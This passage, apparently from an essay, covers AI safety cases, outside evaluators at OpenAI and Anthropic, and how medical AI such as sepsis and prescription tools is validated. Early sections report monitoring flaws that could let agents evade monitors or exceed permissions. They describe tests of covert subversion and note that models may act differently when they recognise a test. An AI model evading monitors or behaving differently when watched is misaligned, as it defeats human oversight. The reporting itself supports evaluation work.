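Giving each reviewer a veto makes it easier to stop a run than to continue one. The dissent also gives somebody the job of finding problems, which will probably work better than asking busy executives to spot them unaided. But all three executives work for the company that wants the model. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee would see the documents, and auditors would get enough access to check the claims in them.

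OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability may bring unforeseen behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks the proposals would greatly improve on current practice but still wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that a list of risks can omit the one that matters. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power to object isn't limited to one level of management.

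The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a good case for a training run would not justify using the model afterwards. OpenAI's November post covers the later steps. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own alignment (its tendency to do what people want) and on controls built into the system. The review before internal use deserves particular care because the model then gets access to things it could not reach in the sandbox.

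### Evaluators inside the companies

So far, AI companies have mostly judged their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already tried a small external review of its monitoring system. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety organisations, each sent one researcher to examine it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards,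 but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, computers and internal tools. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in categories where it considers the risk of leaks too high, such as the internal design of its models.

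OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Main question | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards notice? | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | How did the model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways existing tests missed? | One training run at first; a wider check of monitoring still to be agreed |
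| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity reveal during training? | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be published |

Apollo will test claims that matter directly for unsupervised work, including the claim that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. This is an improvement on the arrangement with METR and Redwood, who could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their summary.

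Mowshowitz and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. The engagements are short. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages or veto training or release, and OpenAI limits which employees they may talk to. Mowshowitz's most useful criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could confirm that a monitor raises the right alerts without learning whether staff pause the run when an alert is still unexplained after 30 minutes.

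## Live practice or separate trials

Most of the AI systems described so far built at least part of their record while serving real people. IDx-DR, the eye disease AI, is the main exception, because its maker finished a trial before clinics could use it. People who favour live validation think tests before release reveal too little about ordinary use. Those who favour separate trials reply that ordinary use may never show whether patients are better off.

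### Good results that did not travel

Nicholson Price doubts that clinicians can supervise AI well. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he cites as a warning a pneumonia algorithm that read chest X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital instead of signs of disease.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested pneumonia-detection models on 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network in Indiana. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai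 and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without examining the lungs, would score 0.861. Software could tell which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal marker that staff place in the corner of the picture. To check whether the model was relying on the hospital, Zech and colleagues varied how common pneumonia was at each one in the training data. When it was equally common at both, the model scored 0.739 on X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When it was 99 times as common at Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

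The original model did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital where it had trained, so "failed" is still too strong a word for it. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so the 0.931 figure overstated its performance even at those two hospitals. Models trained at a single hospital did clearly worse elsewhere in two of four comparisons, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a drop there.

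The Epic Sepsis Model, which Bergman cites in arguing for local validation, was already in use when outside researchers found its weaknesses. Epic Systems released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 across nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. Habib (2021), in an editorial on the study, gives the model's sensitivity as 33%, which means it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

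Results also varied from hospital to hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

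The second version of Epic's sepsis model did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, similar to or higher than the company's own 0.83 to 0.86. But the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's alarm setting could therefore get far too many alerts or miss many patients. Even with the right setting, 74 to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis.

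These cases are good evidence for checking a developer's results locally, but weaker evidence for live validation, because researchers can find such problems without letting an AI decide anything. Zech and colleagues used stored X-rays, and the Michigan team used records of past hospital stays. Live use also produces evidence only if somebody collects it. Epic released its second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but Wong and colleagues knew of no earlier outside validation that covered several centres.

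### Speed, rare harms and the cost of waiting

A trial can outlast the version of the software it tests. *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials involving interventions* reviewed 65 randomised trials of prediction tools, more than half of which used traditional statistics. The trials recruited patients over a median of 12 months. A company that rewrites its AI's instructions every few weeks would go through many versions in that time.

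Researchers can partly solve this by testing the service as it changes instead of a single version. They would allow updates during the trial, record which version each patient used, and rerun a fixed set of tests after every change. The result would be an average over several versions, which is less precise but closer to what patients will get. Live validation has the same problem with updates.

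Trials are also small, with a median of 435 patients in the same review. If half of those patients used the AI and none came to serious harm, the trial would rule out only a harm rate above about 1.4%, by the rule of three. A live service with 100,000 renewals and no serious harm would rule out a rate above 3 in 100,000. Robotaxi companies face the same difficulty in measuring deaths per mile.

The larger number helps only if somebody would notice the harm and connect it with the AI. This is fairly easy if the AI triples a dose, because the mistake is visible in the prescription. Kidney failure is harder to trace to the AI, because some patients who take blood pressure drugs develop it whether an AI or a doctor renews the prescription. If 40 of 100,000 patients had kidney failure, nobody could tell from that number whether the AI had caused any of it. To detect such harms, a live service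 needs a comparison group as much as a trial does.

The moral argument for starting early is that waiting also hurts people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy hopes that automated prescription renewals will reduce clinicians' workload, prevent gaps in treatment and reach more patients. According to the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*, three scholars of medicine and law, Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen, accept that such a service might help people keep taking their medicine. They worry more about drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and patients whose health can change quickly.

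Suppose that every month 1,000 patients run out of tablets because they can't see a doctor, and that 1% of them come to harm as a result. If an AI could renew all their prescriptions and harmed only 0.2%, delaying its use by a year would result in 96 more people being harmed. If it harmed 1.5%, the same delay would prevent harm to 60 people. A trial would help to find out how often the AI causes harm, so the possible harm from delay can't by itself justify skipping one.

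But the example does show that the right comparison depends on the patient. An AI that makes more mistakes than a doctor may still help someone who would otherwise go without tablets. A trial for people without a doctor should compare the AI with what they would otherwise get, which may be a pharmacist's emergency refill or nothing. Comparing it only with prompt care from a good physician could lead to the rejection of a service that would have helped them.

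### What a comparison group adds

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment succeeded for about 98% of the patients whose clinicians had the AI, and about as often for patients whose clinicians didn't. A live pilot with no comparison group could have reported the 98% as the AI's success. Similarly, most people who renew a blood pressure prescription stay out of hospital whoever renews it, so without a comparison group, the AI gets credit for outcomes that would have happened anyway.

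Comparing patients before and after they join doesn't solve this. People often look for help when they are doing badly and then improve somewhat on their own. Those who bother to renew a prescription are also likely to be more careful about taking it than those who don't. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

A trial's protocol also specifies in advance what the researchers will measure. If a company tracks ten unrelated outcomes for an AI that has no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a "significant" improvement by luck. If the company named one main outcome beforehand, the chance of a false improvement in that outcome would be 5% or less. A pilot can adopt the same rule, but a company that publishes only a monthly dashboard can pick the most favourable figure afterwards.

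Trials are not always rigorous. In the review of 65 trials, about half took place at a single centre, and in three-quarters the participants or staff knew who had the tool. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive result on their main outcome. AI may be that useful, but researchers may also have chosen outcomes that were easy to improve or left disappointing trials unpublished.

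Companies pay for many trials as well as for pilots, so they have reason to want good results from both. The pressure is greater in a pilot because supervision costs money every day. If a physician's review hypothetically cost $5, Doctronic would lose money on every supervised $4 renewal and could earn it back only after graduation. It would also have customers and perhaps investors expecting the service to grow. In a trial, the sponsor can at least give up control, as IDx did.

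### Whose skill does the record show?

Epic's first sepsis model shows how a doctor's skill can end up in an AI's score. The developers defined the start of sepsis as when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues note that the model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them therefore raised the model's score, and the model seemed to have predicted what the doctor already knew. The Michigan team removed scores from patients whom the model had flagged only after a clinician had intervened. With this change and a stricter definition of sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.63.

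Wong and colleagues repeated this check on the second version by counting only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so that version does seem to add information beyond what clinicians had already acted on.

The record of a supervised prescribing service has a similar problem. As a remedy, Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to judge medical AI as an independent tool, testing it with as little help from clinicians as possible and then having experts check random samples once it is on the market. This would produce the right evidence for a decision about unsupervised work. But testing this way in a live service would also expose patients to mistakes a physician would have caught, so it is safer to begin with recorded cases or with decisions that nobody acts on.

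A separate trial doesn't automatically avoid the problem. If physicians approve every decision during the trial, it measures how the AI performs with physicians, however carefully researchers assign patients. The trial has to test the arrangement people intend to use afterwards.

### When a pilot becomes research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research on people normally needs approval from an ethics board, and usually their informed consent. Ordinary care doesn't need the board's approval, and neither does most work a hospital does to improve its own service.

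Utah's pilot fits neither category neatly. It has planned phases and measurements, and the state office says its main purpose is to gather evidence. But patients come to renew a prescription, and the results will mainly inform one state's decision about one company. The federal research rules apply mainly to government-funded work, so they may not cover a pilot that a private company pays for itself. The FDA has separate rules for medical device trials, which would matter if Doctronic's AI counts as a device. Parikh, Gerke and Cohen discuss whether the AI should go through FDA review before use.

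Review boards are more lenient when an AI's output does not affect care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* explains that studies of this kind, known as "shadow mode", typically qualify for a faster review, although the board must still decide whether the software is a medical device. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that local managers at an English hospital, where radiologists could not see the AI's findings, were able to approve the work as a "service evaluation".

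This leniency is reasonable as long as nobody acts on the output. Once an AI's decisions take effect, they are the main risk to the patient, and writing a paper about them adds little risk. Yet under the present rules, the paper often triggers the review. Oddly, hospitals could switch on Epic's sepsis alerts as part of ordinary care, but Wong and colleagues needed approval from a board at every site to study how well the alerts worked.

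### What patients are told and whether they can refuse

Consent to research is supposed to cover more than the use of a product. *The clinical investigator-subject relationship* describes the usual practice, in which researchers explicitly tell patients that they are joining a study, what the risks are, and what alternatives they have, such as standard care. On this view, consent allows scientific aims to take precedence over a patient's own interests.

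A Utah patient must acknowledge Doctronic's disclosures before using the service. The contract doesn't require the disclosures to include the pilot's current phase, how often physicians have disagreed with the AI, or whether a physician will read her prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The last would probably matter most to her, and Doctronic could disclose it in one sentence.

The disclosure should also make clear how patients' data will be used. The contract forbids Doctronic to sell users' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports that the company has said it won't train future models on patient data. That is hard to reconcile with its proposal, which describes feeding clinical outcomes back into training. Patients can't meaningfully agree until the company explains which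 is correct.

A patient can refuse by closing the app, but how free that choice is depends on her alternatives. She loses little if she has a regular doctor, but she has hardly any choice when she is down to three tablets and has no appointment. A pilot could give her a real choice by offering renewal by a physician at the same price and speed. This would cost the company money, though perhaps not much during prior review, when a physician has to read the case anyway.

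Pedestrians near a robotaxi can't refuse to take part. Where individual consent is impossible, the public has to rely on a regulator to decide for it, so the regulator's independence matters more.

### Who pays for an injury

Doctronic's contract requires it to cover the cost of claims against the state office and the licensing division arising from the pilot. An injured patient who sued would still have to prove that the AI's renewal caused her injury and, in an ordinary negligence case, that someone was careless. Both would be hard to prove if her kidneys had failed slowly over a year.

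Classifying the pilot as research would give an injured patient only limited protection. For studies with more than minimal risk, federal rules require researchers to tell participants whether compensation is available, but they don't require anyone to provide it. A no-fault fund would protect her better. The company would pay into it for each renewal, and she would have to show only that the renewal had probably harmed her. This seems fair because the pilot is partly meant to learn from her case for the benefit of later patients.

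### Should care and research be one activity?

Many of these difficulties come from drawing a sharp line between treating patients and learning from them. The US Institute of Medicine has promoted a "learning healthcare system", in which hospitals continually study their own care and use the results to improve it. Kass, Faden and colleagues, in *The Research-Treatment Distinction*, argue that as the two activities merge, the distinction becomes a poor guide to what needs ethical oversight. Faden told Relias Media, in *Call to revamp ethical framework on human research*, that without their labels, such projects "look exactly the same".

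The line between research and practice also creates bad incentives. Faden, Kass and Goodman, in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, point out that only research is subject to burdensome oversight, so people have a reason to redesign projects to avoid the label. An AI company could do this by calling its study a pilot and dropping the comparison group, which would weaken the evidence without protecting anyone.

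Faden and colleagues would replace the line between research and care with seven obligations that apply to both. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* lists five for the health system: respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgement, give each patient optimal care, avoid imposing non-clinical risks and burdens, and address health inequalities. The other two are that clinicians and institutions should keep learning from their work, and that patients should contribute to the common purpose of improving care. In this framework, respect for patients includes involving them in decisions about what to study, being open about what is studied and acting on the results, as well as using consent forms.

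This would improve on Utah's arrangements in some ways, since the state and the company would have to explain openly what they are learning. But it doesn't clearly justify letting an AI prescribe alone. Faden and colleagues' leading examples are quality improvement and studies that compare treatments already in use. If doctors already prescribe two blood pressure drugs equally readily, a patient loses little by being assigned to either. Letting an AI prescribe without a physician removes a protection she would normally have, so it may violate the obligation to give each patient optimal care unless her alternatives are worse. A duty to contribute is also easier to accept when it is owed to a public hospital than to a company that will own the resulting product.

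*Genomic testing in healthcare* supports the view that respect should go beyond consent forms but raises doubts about who decides what a learning health care system learns and whether the benefits outweigh the burdens on patients. *Learning health care systems* (Wouters, van der Graaf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four models with different ethical implications. One makes it easier for patients to join studies, another routinely analyses health records, and a more ambitious one changes care based on the analysis and then evaluates the results. An AI in shadow mode is close to the model that analyses records, and permission for shadow mode shouldn't carry over to an AI that renews prescriptions.

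The most practical proposal, from *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research*, is to have separate committees oversee this kind of work and balance the risk to participants against the duty to improve care. For an AI, review would be lightest during shadow mode and strictest just before the AI starts working unsupervised. Ethics boards usually concentrate instead on the start of a study, when a physician is still checking everything.

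### Four designs for one renewal service

There are options besides live validation and separate trials. A hypothetical health system with 20 clinics wants an AI to renew prescriptions for its 24,000 patients with high blood pressure, which their doctors do now. The health system could use any of four designs, or several in turn.

| Design | Who decides the patient's renewal | What it would reveal | What it would leave unknown |
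|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The doctor | Technical faults and disagreements at each clinic | What happens when the AI's decisions take effect |
| Blinded independent review | The doctor | Whether the AI makes more bad decisions than doctors do | Effects on health |
| Randomised introduction | The AI for some patients, the doctor for others | Whether patients do better or worse | Very rare harms |
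| Stepped rollout by site | The AI, at more clinics every two months | Effects in ordinary service and differences between clinics | Slow harms that appear after every clinic has switched |

Shadow mode can catch a fault that would affect every case before it does any harm. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes its use with an AI that reads ultrasound pictures of infants' kidneys and predicts which blockages will need surgery. The AI had an AUC of 0.90 in development, but on new patients it scored 0.50 and labelled every kidney as blocked. The new patients were younger on average, but the main cause was that the hospital had saved their pictures in a different file format. After the team corrected this, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 on a further group. None of the AI's mistakes affected an infant's care.

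In the 20 clinics, shadow mode might similarly reveal that one clinic's records list doses in a way the AI misreads. Two months would cover about 4,000 patients. To test the interview too, the clinics could have patients answer the AI's questions and then speak to a doctor who hadn't seen their answers. If patients mentioned far more painkillers to the doctor than to the AI, the clinics would know its questions needed work. This would take patients a few minutes, and they should be able to decline. The AI might also behave differently in shadow mode than it would later if it can tell that nobody will act on its answers, as some models do when they recognise a test.

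Silent trials still lack agreed standards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found that practice varied widely. The team quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI.

For a blinded review, the clinics could take 400 of the AI's decisions from the shadow period and 400 decisions by doctors. Physicians with no stake in the product would judge them without knowing whether the AI or a doctor had made each one. Someone would first have to put the notes into a standard form, since an AI's writing style can reveal which notes are its own. If doctors made a bad decision in about 5% of cases, this sample would probably show whether the AI made them twice as often.

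Neither of these designs measures patients' health, so the clinics would next need to let some of the AI's decisions take effect. They could run a randomised introduction, assigning consenting patients either to the AI, with a physician reading every renewal later the same day, or to a doctor as usual. The main outcome might be whether a patient has tablets for at least 80% of the next six months. If 70% of patients manage this now, the study would need about 1,250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. This is a tenth of the system's patients, so the study could finish within about eight months.

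Detecting rare harms would take far more patients. To detect a doubling of serious kidney injuries from 1 to 2 in 1,000, the study would need about 23,500 patients in each group, or nearly twice as many as the 20 clinics have. Several health systems would have to pool their results, or the clinics would have to accept that they can't rule out such an increase before the AI starts working unsupervised, and keep checking for it afterwards.

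In a stepped rollout, four clinics chosen at random would start using the AI, and four more would join every two months. The clinics still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Suppose the share of patients who run out of tablets falls from 20% to 14% at the clinics with the AI, but also falls from 20% to 17% at the others because local pharmacies have begun sending reminders. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full drop of 6 percentage points to the AI, although only about 3 points are due to it. If something went badly wrong in the first two months, the other 16 clinics would be unaffected.

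This design also suits software that behaves differently from place to place, as Epic's model did, because staff can check the AI at each clinic before moving to the next. Its weakness is that 20 clinics provide much less independent information than 24,000 separately assigned patients. The effect of a major update halfway through would also be hard to separate from the effects of other changes at the time.

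After about eight months every clinic would have the AI, and there would be no comparison group left just as slow harms might begin to show. The system could avoid this by continuing to assign a random 5% of willing patients to doctors. These 1,200 people would be too few to reveal a rare injury, but they would show whether blood pressure control began to differ between the two groups. Treating them would also keep the doctors in practice.
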